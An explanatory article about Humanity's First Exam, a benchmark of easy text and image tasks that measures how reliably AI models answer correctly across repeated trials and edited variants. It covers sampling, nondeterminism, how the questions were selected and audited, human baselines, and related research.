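# How Humanity's First Exam measures the consistency of AI models' answers

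## What the exam is and why one model gives different answers

Humanity's First Exam is a benchmark, a standard set of questions for comparing AI models. Its questions are easy. One comes with a picture of coffee mugs and asks, "How many coffee mugs in the forefront do not have steam rising from them?" The answer is 4. A language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini) gets this question and three similar ones six times each, with no memory of its earlier answers. The exam's main score estimates how often a model gets all four questions in such a group right every time.

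Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, launched the exam on 24 November 2026 on Kaggle, a Google-owned website for data-science competitions and AI benchmarks. The accompanying paper, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), explains how the exam was built and reports how 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic did. All nine authors work at Google, so the company wrote an exam that tests its own models, though OpenAI's models took the top two places. Kaggle hosts a live leaderboard and a public sample of 112 questions. The other 432 questions are private so that developers cannot train their models on them.

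*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, 2026), a post on Google's blog, announced a Kaggle hackathon alongside the benchmark. According to *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026), entrants have three weeks, until 15 December 2026, to submit everyday questions that current models still get wrong. The prizes are $50,000 worth of Kaggle merchandise. Google wants the entries because an exam of this kind quickly becomes outdated. Once models answer all of its questions correctly every time, it can no longer be used to compare them.

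The exam has 544 prompts, or questions for a model. Of these, 228 are text alone and 316 combine text with an image. The prompts form 136 families of four, each with one original question and three edited versions meant to test the same skill. The mug question belongs to a family about counting objects, and other families cover skills such as naming colors, sorting lists and following the direction of an arrow. Every model answers every prompt six times, which makes 3,264 answers per model. Each independently generated answer is a trial, which Kelly and colleagues call a "rollout".

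### The first exam and the last

The name plays on Humanity's Last Exam, an earlier benchmark that tests expert knowledge with 2,500 questions in more than 100 subjects. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and a consortium of contributors wrote it because models were already scoring above 90% on popular older tests, which left little room to measure progress (*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, 2026). The center hoped it would be "the final closed-ended academic benchmark of its kind", which presumably explains the "Last" (quoted by the forecasting site Good Judgment Open in *Which organization's model will be ranked first as of 18 December 2026*, 2026). A sample question that Texas A&M (2026) reproduced shows an inscription from a Roman tombstone and asks for a translation of the part in Palmyrene, an ancient Aramaic dialect. Very few people can do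 that, whereas almost anyone can do a First Exam task such as counting mugs.

Kelly and colleagues say that hard exams measure a model's "ceiling", the most difficult thing it can do, while theirs measures its "floor", the easy things it does without fail. The floor is worth measuring because the capabilities of AI models are "jagged", meaning that what they can and cannot do does not follow what people find hard. A model that can read Palmyrene may still fail to count mugs. AI systems have contributed to computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics and reached gold-medal level at the world finals of collegiate programming, yet leading models still miscount objects in a picture.

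### Sampling and temperature

Jaggedness explains how a strong model can fail an easy question, but not how it can get that question right on Monday and wrong on Tuesday. That inconsistency comes mostly from how language models produce text.

A model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software around it turns those scores into probabilities and draws one token at random, with likelier tokens coming up more often. This random draw is called sampling. The chosen token joins the text, and the process repeats. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article from the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab, opens by noting that ChatGPT gives different results when someone repeats a question, and that sampling alone makes this unsurprising.

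A setting called temperature controls how widely the draws spread. In the usual formula, the software divides each token's score *s* by the temperature *T* and makes the token's probability proportional to e^(*s*/*T*). A low temperature exaggerates the differences between scores, so the favorite nearly always wins, while a high temperature flattens them. Suppose that a model looking at the mugs gives the tokens "4", "5" and "3" scores of 2, 1 and 0, and that nothing else has a realistic chance. (These scores are invented, and the percentages below are rounded.)

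| Temperature | Chance of "4" | Chance of "5" | Chance of "3" | Chance of "4" on all six trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 51% | 31% | 19% | 2% |
| 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 87% | 12% | 2% | 42% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

At temperature 1, the model strongly favors the right answer but is still unlikely to give it six times in a row. Lowering the temperature fixes that here, but only because "4" has the highest score. If the scores of "4" and "5" were swapped, the model would answer "5" every time at temperature 0, while at temperature 1 it would still be right in about a quarter of its trials.

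Most real models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and each token of that reasoning is also a random draw. Google's Gemini 4 Neon at its highest setting produced an average of 9,852 reasoning tokens per answer in the exam. An unlucky draw early on, such as counting a mug at the back as one at the front, can carry through to the answer. But longer reasoning also gives a model more chances to correct its mistakes, and this seems to matter more, since 16 of the 18 models got a higher main score with their highest reasoning setting than with their lowest common one.

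Kelly and colleagues left the temperature and related settings at each provider's default. This is sensible for a test of everyday behavior, since developers get these settings unless they change them. However, the exam therefore compares models together with their settings. If one company's default temperature is lower than another's, that may explain some of the difference in how much their models' answers vary.

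### Why answers vary even at temperature zero

A model often gives different answers to the same prompt even at temperature 0, where the software always picks the highest-scoring token and the answer should therefore be the same each time.

The underlying cause is rounding. Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, suppose a machine that keeps three significant digits adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A language model does an enormous number of these additions for each token.

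The graphics processors (GPUs) that run most models do many calculations in parallel, but the operations that a model uses to generate text generally do not depend on which part of the chip finishes first. Thinking Machines Lab argues that it is mostly wrong to explain changes in the order of addition from one run to the next this way, though the explanation is popular. Its researchers ran the same large matrix multiplication on a GPU 1,000 times after a reference run, and the results matched to the last bit.

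The researchers attribute the differences to other people's requests. A server bundles requests that arrive together into a batch, and the software splits up its sums differently depending on the size of the batch. The researchers showed the effect by multiplying one row of numbers by a matrix, first alone and then as part of a block of 2,048 rows. The result for that row changed even though its numbers had not. So a server may do slightly different arithmetic for the mug question when it is busy than when it is quiet, and neither the person asking nor the model can control this. The same thing happens on other kinds of chips, including Google's TPUs.

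These differences are tiny and usually do not matter. But when two tokens have almost the same score, a rounding error can decide which one scores higher, and the rest of the response builds on that choice. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* presents evidence that batch size, GPU count and GPU version can all change a model's responses significantly. The problem is worst in models that reason at length, where a small difference in the early tokens can lead to a different line of reasoning and different accuracy.

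Engineers can remove this source of variation by making the software add in the same order whatever the batch size, though this slows it down. Thinking Machines Lab published routines that do this, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how developers built them into SGLang, a program for running language models. In the exam, this source of variation is probably minor compared with ordinary sampling, though Kelly and colleagues did not try to separate the two. Perfect repeatability would not make a model trustworthy, because the answer it gave in all six trials might still be wrong, or might change when someone reworded the question. This is one reason the exam varies its questions as well as repeating them.

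### Reliability, consistency and calibration

Kelly and colleagues define reliability as "whether a model consistently produces correct outputs". They explicitly exclude the word's other common meaning, whether the service stays up and responds. But the exam counts a failed or empty response as a wrong answer, so a technical fault could lower a model's score. In the launch results, errors in the testing setup, such as a malformed response or an exhausted usage quota, spoiled only 5 of 58,752 trials.

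A reliable model has to be correct as well as consistent. A model is consistent on a prompt if it gets the same result each time, right or wrong, so one that incorrectly answers that there are five mugs without steam on all six trials is perfectly consistent but useless. A persistent failure is a prompt that a model gets wrong on all six trials, and an intermittent failure is one that it gets right on one to five of them. Averaged across the models, each type of failure accounts for roughly half of the gap between the main score and a perfect score.

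The balance between persistent and intermittent errors differs greatly between models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which came first, had a 97.9% chance of getting a prompt right at least once in four tries, averaged over all the prompts, and a 97.5% chance of getting it right on all four. Because the gap is so small, almost all of its errors must be persistent, and it gets about 2% of the prompts wrong on all four tries. For Google's small Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which came last, the same two figures were 83.6% and 52.6%, so it gets a large share of the prompts right on some tries and wrong on others. Taking the most common answer from several runs might help Flash-Lite considerably, but it would do almost nothing for GPT-6.2 Astra.

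Many models can also fail persistently on the same question. On one spatial reasoning question, 15 of the 18 models made mistakes and 78 of the 108 trials were wrong, while the three other questions in its family produced only 11 wrong trials in total. Random sampling would not concentrate errors on a single question like that, so something about the question misleads models from different companies in much the same way.

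The exam marks answers only as right or wrong, which limits the data. A model that gives the wrong answers 3, 5 and 6 on different trials gets the same scores as one that gives the wrong answer 5 each time, although a user who asked twice would notice a problem only with the first.

Calibration is a separate property, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 80% confidence, about 80% of them are right. A model could miscount the mugs on half of its trials and still be well calibrated, if it gave each count a 50% chance of being right. Such a model would be unreliable, but much safer to use than one that made the same mistakes with full confidence, because its user would know which answers to check.

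The exam does not measure whether models can tell when they are wrong, and a wrong answer scores zero with or without a warning. The closest evidence comes from Kelly and colleagues, who had another model, Claude Fable 5.2, label the types of failure in the wrong answers. Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives on 39% of the prompts they got wrong, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. When Gemini 4 Carbon repeated the labeling, the figures were 26%, 10% and 6%, so the order held but the size of the gap depends on which model does the labeling. Nobody labeled the correct answers, so Anthropic's models may be better at sensing their own mistakes, or they may hedge just as often when they are right.

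## How the 544 easy questions were chosen

A model's score depends on which easy questions it gets. Kelly and colleagues wanted questions that most people can answer and that at least one current AI model had got wrong, so they did not choose them at random. Between May and July 2026 they wrote 321 original questions and turned 315 of them into families of five, more than half of which they later threw out.

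### From viral mistakes to 20 skills

Kelly and colleagues started by collecting widely shared posts on X and Reddit that showed new AI models making silly mistakes. The mistakes fell into five broad areas: logical reasoning, visual perception, basic arithmetic and counting, following constraints, and questions with a false premise. They left out image-generation tasks because they wanted text answers that a grader could mark objectively. They then built a pilot set of 500 prompts, adding questions from public lists of model failures and from elementary reasoning exams.

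The pilot showed that five areas were too few, because one question often tested several skills. For example, a model asked which of two pictured clocks is ahead can misread a clock or compare the times wrongly, and a wrong answer doesn't show which mistake it made. The team therefore labeled the pilot questions more finely and grouped similar labels, which gave 23 separate skills. They wrote new questions for the exam, presumably because models could have seen the viral ones in training.

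Twenty of the 23 skills made it into the final exam:

| Group | Families | Skills (number of families) |
|---|---|---|
| Vision | 51 | Object counting (12), reading text and symbols (11), arrows and pointers (11), color identification (10), graphs and charts (7) |
| Math and algorithmic | 40 | Constraint satisfaction (13), following symbolic rules (8), editing sequences (6), quantitative reasoning (5), sorting and ordering (5), basic arithmetic (3) |
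| Spatial and positional | 27 | Spatial reasoning (17), tracking positions (6), geometry and shapes (4) |
| Reasoning and language | 18 | Commonsense and physical reasoning (4), pattern recognition (4), spotting things that never happened (3), implied meaning (3), cause and effect (2), logical deduction (2) |

Constraint satisfaction means following an instruction that conflicts with how a model usually responds, such as a ban on a certain word or a requirement to use an unusual format. Tracking positions means keeping track of where an object is through a series of moves. A question about implied meaning might require recognizing obvious sarcasm. One of the color questions shows a sentence in letters of different colors and asks, "What color is the second letter in every word?" The answer is a list of six colors, and all four people who tried it got it right.

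Spatial reasoning has 17 families and logical deduction has two, so spatial reasoning counts more than eight times as much toward a model's main score. The number of families in each skill partly reflects where models were failing in mid-2026, because the writers discarded questions that every model they tried always answered correctly. It does not reflect how often people need each skill. Three skills had candidate questions but dropped out because no family in them survived the later checks: structural analogies ("A is to B as C is to what?"), judging what is most probable, and calculations with dates and times. The exam therefore has no category for working out dates, although people often ask chatbots to do this.

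### Three review tags and a panel of models

Each seed, the original question in a family, had to test a single skill and get a yes on three review tags: Simplicity, Relatability and Shock Value. Simplicity means the task and the failure are easy to explain. Relatability means an ordinary person can solve the question with common sense or perception, without special knowledge. Shock Value means a leading model's failure looks absurd next to its other abilities.

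Kelly and colleagues call these tags "virality criteria", which fits a project that began with viral posts. But Shock Value selects for mistakes that look bad, which are not always the most harmful. Overlooking one condition in a long email might harm a user more than miscounting mugs, though it looks less ridiculous and nobody would share a screenshot of it.

The writers also tested each seed four times on each of five models, and kept it only if at least one answer was wrong. This calibration panel consisted of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

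A seed qualifies if even one of the 20 answers from the five models is wrong, so questions that models nearly always get right can still pass. If each answer independently has a 95% chance of being correct, the models will make at least one mistake 64% of the time. At 99%, they will do so 18% of the time.

Many of the questions probably qualified because of mistakes by the weakest model on the panel, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. On the finished exam, it has only a 49% chance of getting an average prompt right four times out of four at its highest reasoning effort (the setting that controls how much a model thinks before it answers), and a 21% chance at low effort. It could plausibly have supplied the required failure alone on half or more of the final prompts. Kelly and colleagues do not report the panel's effort settings or which model's mistake qualified each prompt, so we can't assume that every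 question once stumped a leading model.

From 26 June to 26 July the writers added four edited versions, or variants, to each seed, aiming to keep the difficulty the same. Two models that had just come out, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8, joined the panel for this stage, and each variant had to make at least one of the seven models fail. For six seeds the writers could not come up with four such variants, so they dropped those seeds. After that came a test on people, a quality audit and a final trim:

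| Stage | Families | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds that passed the tags and the panel | (321 seeds) | 321 |
| Seeds with four variants each | 315 | 1,575 |
| Families whose seed at least three of four people solved | 251 | 1,255 |
| Families that passed the quality audit | 136 | 680 |
| Families after losing one variant each | 136 | 544 |

### How easy the questions are for people

Before the human test, the only evidence that the questions were easy was the reviewers' opinion. Kelly and colleagues then had four people solve each of the 315 seeds independently. The solvers worked at their own pace with pen and paper or a plain scratchpad. They could not use AI, web search, calculators, code, word counters or copy and paste, because the models would have no tools either. No one solved a seed they had written or reviewed, but the rule allowed solvers who had worked on other seeds, which might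 have taught them what kind of trap to expect.

The solvers gave 1,260 answers and got 80.3% of them right. Their median time was 1.5 minutes per seed. About half of the seeds were solved by all four people, and another 29% by three of the four. At least two people got the remaining 64 seeds wrong.

One in five is a high error rate for elementary questions. A reviewer marked the answers and attributed 244 of the 248 mistakes to the person rather than the question. Some mistakes were clerical. When people were asked on one seed for all the capital letters in a sentence, three of the four left one out or added one. Other mistakes look a lot like those models make. When asked about an event that never happened, three of four people named a real treaty.

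The team removed the 64 seeds that fewer than three people had solved, along with their variants. On the 136 seeds in the final exam, people answered correctly 494 times out of 544 (90.8%). The exam also has 544 prompts, but this is a coincidence, since each seed had four solvers and each family has four prompts. The median time was 1 minute on the visual and spatial seeds, and also on the 86 seeds that all four people solved. So "easy" here seems to mean that most people get the answer right with a little care rather than at a glance.

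The 90.8% also overestimates how well other people would do, because the team chose the seeds using the same answers that it then averaged. Suppose all the seeds are equally hard and each person has an 80% chance of solving any of them. By luck alone, all four people will solve about 41% of the seeds, and exactly three will solve another 41%. If the team keeps only those seeds, accuracy on them will be 87.5%. But they are no easier than the ones it dropped, so four new people would average 80% on them.

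The real seeds differ in difficulty, since 50% of them were solved by all four people, compared with the 41% expected if they were equally hard. The cut therefore removed some harder questions as well as some that people missed by chance. A rough calculation, which is not in the paper, suggests that new solvers would get about 85% of the 136 seeds right. It assumes that the share of people who can solve each seed follows a beta distribution, a standard curve for quantities between 0 and 1, with a mean of 80.3% and enough spread to match the number of seeds that everyone solved. It also assumes that new solvers would be as able as the old ones and that the later audit did not favor easier seeds. The last assumption looks safe, because accuracy was already 90.8% on the 251 seeds that went into the audit.

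With only four solvers per seed, the cut is also imprecise. A question that 60% of people can solve has a 48% chance of passing, and one that 90% can solve has a 5% chance of failing. Some of the final questions are probably harder than their solve rates suggest.

Still, these questions are easy by the standards of the field. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all failed to solve a simple test* describes another test designed to be easy for people and hard for AI, and a panel of more than 400 people averaged 60% on it. But people no longer have a clear lead on the First Exam. Twelve of the 18 ranked models got more than 90.8% of their single trials right, although they answered all 544 prompts and not just the seeds. Nobody has measured how people would do if they had to be right every time.

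Nobody tested the variants on people either, and they make up 408 of the 544 prompts. Whether they are easy depends on how well the writers kept the difficulty the same. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge this gap and point out that models fail seeds and variants at similar rates. This is only indirect evidence, since an edit that makes no difference to a model, such as moving objects closer together in a picture, might still make a question harder for a person.

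The results suggest that the models don't fail mainly on questions that people find hard. The 18 models' main scores average 64.0% on the 86 families whose seed all four people solved, and 66.8% on the 50 families whose seed one person missed. The difference is small, but the second average would be lower if the models struggled with the same questions as people. On 60 of the 86 seeds that all four people solved, at least one model gave at least one wrong answer.

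### The quality audit

Auditors removed 115 of the 251 remaining families, or 46%. They looked for ambiguous wording or pictures, wrong reference answers, answers that would confuse the automatic grader, and variants that no longer matched the skill or logic of their seed. They removed the whole family if the seed or at least two of its variants had such a problem.

Faulty questions are common in older benchmarks as well. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) examined samples from 15 popular benchmarks, including tests of school mathematics, reading comprehension and questions about photographs. They gave the questions to several leading models and checked by hand every question that any model got wrong. In one math problem, the number of cattle stalls changed from ten to twenty halfway through. Another question asked whether a baby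 was wearing socks, though it was impossible to tell from the photograph. They removed 662 of the 3,662 questions, or 18%, and corrected the reference answers of others. Questions about photographs were by far the worst, with 352 of 600 removed. In most of the 15 benchmarks, more than half of the apparent model failures came from faulty questions or reference answers.

This helps to explain why the First Exam's audit found so much to remove. When writers keep only the questions that a model gets wrong, they also collect the questions whose reference answers are wrong. Suppose that writers draft 1,000 questions, of which 50 are faulty. Suppose also that all the faulty questions make some model "fail", and that a tenth of the 950 sound ones do too. The writers will keep 50 faulty questions and 95 sound ones. The share of faulty questions has risen from 5% to 34%, although nobody has become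 more careless. (These numbers are invented.)

The 46% is not directly comparable with the 18% that Vendrow and colleagues removed, because each family has five prompts and so more chances of a fault. If faults were independent and equally likely in every prompt, each prompt would need about a 26% chance of a fault for the audit to remove 46% of families. That rate is higher than the average for the 15 older benchmarks but much lower than the rate for the photograph questions, and more than half of the First Exam's prompts include an image.

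The audit removed 115 seeds, which is odd because the earlier reviewer had blamed only 4 of 248 wrong human answers on the questions. Kelly and colleagues do not break down the removals by cause, but from their figures, people's accuracy on the removed seeds works out at 90.9%, almost exactly the same as on the 136 that the audit kept. If many of the removed seeds had had wrong reference answers, people would have appeared to do badly on them, so most of the faults were probably in the variants or the grading. Some seeds could also have been ambiguous without lowering people's accuracy, if all four solvers happened to read the question as its writer did. Either way, the audit was an important check on the variants, because no human solvers had tried them.

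The auditors looked at items that models had flagged, and according to the acknowledgments, Gemini helped audit the dataset. They also used outputs from some of the models that the exam now ranks. Using models this way saves a lot of work, and Vendrow and colleagues used a similar method, but they warn that it misses any faulty question on which all the models agree with the reference answer. It can also raise scores slightly. If auditors look hardest at the questions that strong models get "wrong", they will find more of the faults that lowered those models' scores than of the faults that raised them.

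The last step, dropping one variant from each family to leave four prompts, probably lowered scores. If the audit had flagged a single variant, the team dropped that one. Otherwise they dropped a redundant variant that models answered correctly more often than the others. Kelly and colleagues mention the use of model outputs in both steps as a limitation but do not estimate its effect on scores.

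Vendrow and colleagues found that even after they cleaned up benchmarks of simple tasks, no leading model of early 2025 got a perfect score on most of them. They argue that a test of reliability should be clean enough that a model could score 100%, so that every wrong answer is the model's fault. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the First Exam meets that standard, because most of it is private.

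### What selection by model failure does to the scores

GPT-6.2 Astra, the top model, got 2.2% of its trials wrong. The writers threw out every question that the whole panel always answered correctly, possibly a great many, so this figure is not the model's error rate on easy everyday questions. Kelly and colleagues say that the questions are not "a uniform sample of everyday queries". If the writers discarded nine drafts for each one they kept, and GPT-6.2 Astra would have got all of the discarded ones right, its error rate on the full set of drafts would be about 0.2%. The paper does not say how many drafts were discarded, so nobody can calculate the actual rate.

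Building tests this way is an old and disputed practice. For *Adversarial NLI* (2019), researchers at UNC Chapel Hill and Facebook had people write examples that a model would get wrong when deciding whether one sentence follows from another. After each of three rounds, the researchers trained a stronger model for the writers to beat. Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) turned the idea into *Dynabench*, a web platform where people look for examples that a model gets wrong but another person gets right. They argued that ordinary benchmarks were no longer informative, because models did very well on them but failed on simple examples. Kelly and colleagues cite both as forerunners, and their human test serves the same purpose as the second person in *Dynabench*. Humanity's Last Exam also used models to select its questions. According to the University of Sydney (2026), its organizers rejected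 any question that a leading model could answer, which is why the first scores were so low.

In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman (2021) objected to how researchers interpreted such tests. Any model that ever makes a mistake will score zero on a test made up entirely of its mistakes, and models that closely resemble it will also do badly. Even a careful person would score zero on a test made up of questions where that person disagreed with the majority. He therefore called absolute scores on these tests "meaningless as measures of model capabilities".

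That verdict is too harsh for the First Exam. Bowman had in mind tests made up of questions that the target model gets wrong, whereas a First Exam question needed only one wrong answer among 20 or 28. GPT-5.5 was on the panel and still got 84.5% of its trials right. But the argument applies in a weaker form, because a First Exam score depends on how hard the writers searched for failures as well as on the model.

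Such tests may also rank models unfairly. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) used 18 models, one at a time, to filter the easy examples out of four existing language tests. The stronger the filtering model, the lower all the models' scores. On one test where most models had scored between 80% and 90%, none scored above 45% after the strongest model had done the filtering. The models' ranking also changed depending on which one did the filtering. A model usually fell several places, and never rose, on a test that the same underlying model had filtered. Human annotators also disagreed most on the examples that survived, another sign that this kind of selection collects doubtful questions.

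Kelly and colleagues tested five of the First Exam's seven panel models for reference, outside the main ranking. The most striking result is for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which got 39% of its single trials right at low effort but had a main score of 0.0%. The zero is probably due more to the model being small and hardly reasoning than to the test being made of its own mistakes. The model's successor, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, was not on the panel and did about as badly with its reasoning turned off, getting 38% of single trials right with a main score of 0.9%.

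A better comparison sets panel models against later, similar models that were not on it, with each at its highest effort:

| Panel model | Main score | Later model not on the panel | Main score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 18.3% | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 18.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.7% | GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 24.6% | Claude Sonnet 5 | 32.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (variants only) | 36.9% | Claude Opus 5 | 47.3% |

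The later model always did better, as one would expect even without a penalty for being on the panel. Each score has a margin of error of 6 to 8 percentage points, and the first two differences are well within it. The two Claude models may have scored lower because they were on the panel, or their successors may just be better. Any penalty seems much smaller than those Phang and colleagues found with their much stricter filter.

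Kelly and colleagues give a good but partial answer to the fairness objection. Of the 18 ranked models, 16 came out after the writing had finished, and the other two, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Gemini 3.6 Flash, came out in its last week. None of the 18 was on the panel, in line with Phang and colleagues' advice not to measure a test's difficulty with the models that filtered it.

A new model may still share blind spots with the same company's older ones. Of the seven models that checked the variants, three were Google's, three were Anthropic's and only one was OpenAI's. If models from the same company do share blind spots, this imbalance would have favored OpenAI, whose models came first and second. That is speculation, and the third-placed model is Google's. Data on which of the seven models failed which questions would help to settle it.

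Gemini generated most of the images, which may also favor Google's models, since they might find such pictures easier to read than other models do. Kelly and colleagues reply that models from other companies scored highest on the prompts with images, so any advantage cannot have been decisive.

### The public and private questions

The 112 public prompts make up 28 of the 136 families, and anyone can download them from Kaggle and reuse them if they give credit. The other 108 families are private.

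Kelly and colleagues picked the public families with item response theory, a statistical method that school test designers use to study their questions. In the version they used, the chance that a model answers a question correctly is 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*))), where *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is its discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates stronger models from weaker ones. For example, on a question with difficulty 0 and discrimination 2, a model of ability 1 has an 88% chance of answering correctly and a model of ability −1 has a 12% chance. If the discrimination is 0.5 instead, the chances are 62% and 38%, so the result is much weaker evidence of which model is better.

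The team estimated these values using 84,864 graded answers from 26 combinations of model and effort setting. They grouped the 136 seeds by skill category and difficulty, then took the 20% with the highest discrimination from each group. They published the resulting 28 seeds, each with its three variants.

The public questions cover the same range of skills and difficulty as the whole exam, but their seeds are better than average at telling models apart, so they are not a random fifth of it. Models rank in almost the same order on the public set as on the whole exam (a rank correlation of 0.97, where 1 would mean an identical order). Some of that agreement is built in, because the public questions are part of the whole exam and the team used models' results to choose them. Running the public set gives a developer a good idea of where a model would rank, but the model's score on the full exam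 might be noticeably different.

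## How one task is asked in four versions

A model might count the mugs in one picture correctly because it can count objects, or because that picture happened to suit it. The three variants in each family help distinguish these cases. Kelly and colleagues made them by editing the seed slightly, for example by renaming people or things, reordering clauses, or changing the layout or appearance of the image. The skill, difficulty and logic of the task should stay the same, but the answer may change.

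### Variants, paraphrases and repeats

A paraphrase of the mug question would keep the picture and change only the wording, perhaps to "How many of the mugs at the front aren't steaming?" The answer would still be 4. A variant could show a new set of mugs, three of which have no steam. A model that had memorized "4" would pass the paraphrase and fail the variant, so variants are a better check that the model is doing the task.

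Variants are also harder to write than paraphrases. If a model gives different answers to a question and its paraphrase, at least one answer must be wrong, even if nobody knows which. Different answers to two variants may both be right, so the writers need a correct reference answer for every version. They also have to judge whether the versions are equally difficult, because each one requires new work from the model.

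Repeating an identical prompt tests a different kind of consistency. Only the random draws and rounding differences described earlier can change a model's answer between trials. The exam uses both repeats and variants because a model can be consistent across one but not the other. For example, a model that gets three prompts right on all six trials and the fourth wrong on all six is perfectly consistent across repeats, but it fails one version of the task.

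Each variant also had to make at least one model on the calibration panel fail. *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* (2026), a study of programming problems, uses almost the same test to measure difficulty, counting a rewritten problem as harder the more panel models fail it after solving the original. So First Exam writers who kept editing until a model failed were in effect looking for harder versions, though they meant to keep the difficulty constant. The seeds had to pass a similar test, so this need not have made variants harder than seeds, but it could have made the versions within a family differ in difficulty. For example, one variant may have qualified because a weak model got one of 28 answers wrong, and another because its picture is confusing.

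### Earlier tests that vary the question

Researchers began to vary test questions partly because they suspected that models had seen the popular ones in training. Srivastava, Annarose M B and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Benchmarks for Robust Evaluation of Reasoning Performance, and the Reasoning Gap*, rewrote 2,060 problems from a well-known mathematics test as small programs that generate new versions. One original problem asks for the probability that the two E's in SIXTEEN will not be next to each other after the letters are shuffled, which is 5/7. The program replaces SIXTEEN with a random string of *n* letters that contains two E's, and the answer becomes (*n* − 2)/*n*. GPT-4 solved the original but only one of three new versions.

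The researchers counted a problem as solved only if a model got the original and all three new versions right, much as the First Exam does with its families. Scores were 58% to 80% lower than on the originals alone, though they expected better prompting to narrow the gap. With a 60% drop, a model that solved half of the original problems would solve only a fifth of them in all four versions.

The gap, which Srivastava and colleagues interpret as a measure of memorization, can also appear without any memorization, because a model must get all four versions right to get credit for a problem. For example, a model that has memorized nothing and has an 80% chance of getting any version of any problem right will get all four right only 41% of the time, a relative drop of 49%.

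Later that year, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, similarly turned 100 elementary school word problems into templates, generated 50 versions of each by changing names and numbers, and tested 25 models. New numbers lowered scores more than new names did. On the original problems, 21 of the models scored above the middle of their range on the new versions, possibly because some of the originals had leaked into the training data.

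Scores also varied between the 50 sets of new versions. For Gemma2-9B, a small Google model, the best set was more than 12 points above the worst. The models always chose the most likely token, so random sampling can't explain the gap. A model unaffected by names and numbers would have scored the same on every set, so the spread shows that these details matter. It doesn't show that some sets were harder than others, because chance alone could produce a gap this large. If a model has an 80% chance of getting each question right, its best score across 50 sets of 100 questions will typically be about 18 points above its worst.

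The same researchers tried bigger edits. When they added conditions to a problem, such as a further price change in a question about the cost of a phone call, accuracy fell and became more variable. Adding irrelevant details reduced accuracy by up to 65%. For example, when a problem about picking kiwis mentioned that five of them were smaller than average, OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted those five from the total. These results are a good reason for the First Exam to limit variants to surface edits.

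The closest forerunner to the First Exam is a riddle about a girl called Alice, which first circulated in 2024. In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) told models how many brothers and sisters Alice has and asked how many sisters her brother has. The answer is one more than the number of Alice's sisters, because Alice is also his sister. They wrote four versions that differed only in the numbers and ran each at least 30 times. GPT-4 almost always failed one version but almost always solved another.

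They also tested the steps separately by asking, about the same family, how many siblings Alice has, how many brothers her sister has, and how many girls there are in total. Models solved all four versions of these control questions, so their trouble with the riddle was not caused by an inability to add small numbers or understand family relationships.

Kelly and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, no other benchmark uses both repeated runs and variants to test models on elementary tasks with text and images. The images are important to that claim because the Alice study had already combined repeats and variants in text, though with only a few riddles.

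More recent models seem to cope better with altered mathematics problems. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), three leading models of that year scored only 1.9 to 3.5 points lower on reworked olympiad problems than on the originals. *Toward Automated Robustness Evaluation of Mathematical Reasoning*, by Hou, Xiao and colleagues, describes a program that searches for a wording that makes a model fail, by repeatedly rewriting a problem and checking that its meaning has not changed. JaggedBench, which Luo, Zhang and colleagues published in 2026, also explores models' weaknesses automatically. Kelly and colleagues list it among the studies that alter hard problems, such as competition mathematics. Their own questions are elementary, so when a model fails after a small edit, it is less likely that the task was at the limit of its abilities.

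### A family about colored letters

Kelly and colleagues print one public family in full. Each of its four prompts comes with a different picture of colored text:

| Prompt | Letters whose color the model must name | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | The second letter of every word, ignoring one-letter words | Red, green, purple, orange, green, red |
| Variant 1 | The third letter of each word in a neon sign | Green, yellow, white, blue, blue |
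| Variant 2 | Every vowel in a phrase | Red, blue, green, black |
| Variant 3 | The second consonant of every word on a whiteboard | Green, red, blue, green, blue |

In all four prompts, the model has to find certain letters and name their colors. The prompts differ in names, clause order and layout, and each also has its own rule for choosing the letters. The seed and variant 1 require counting to a fixed position, variant 2 requires sorting letters into vowels and consonants, and variant 3 requires both sorting and counting. For example, the second letter of "orange" is R and the third is A, but finding the second consonant means skipping the O, counting the R, skipping the A and stopping at the N.

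The length of the answer also affects the difficulty. If a model has an independent 98% chance of naming each color correctly, it will get all six colors of the seed right 89% of the time and all four of variant 2 right 92% of the time. Variant 2 has a more complicated rule than the seed but a shorter answer, so only testing could show which is easier.

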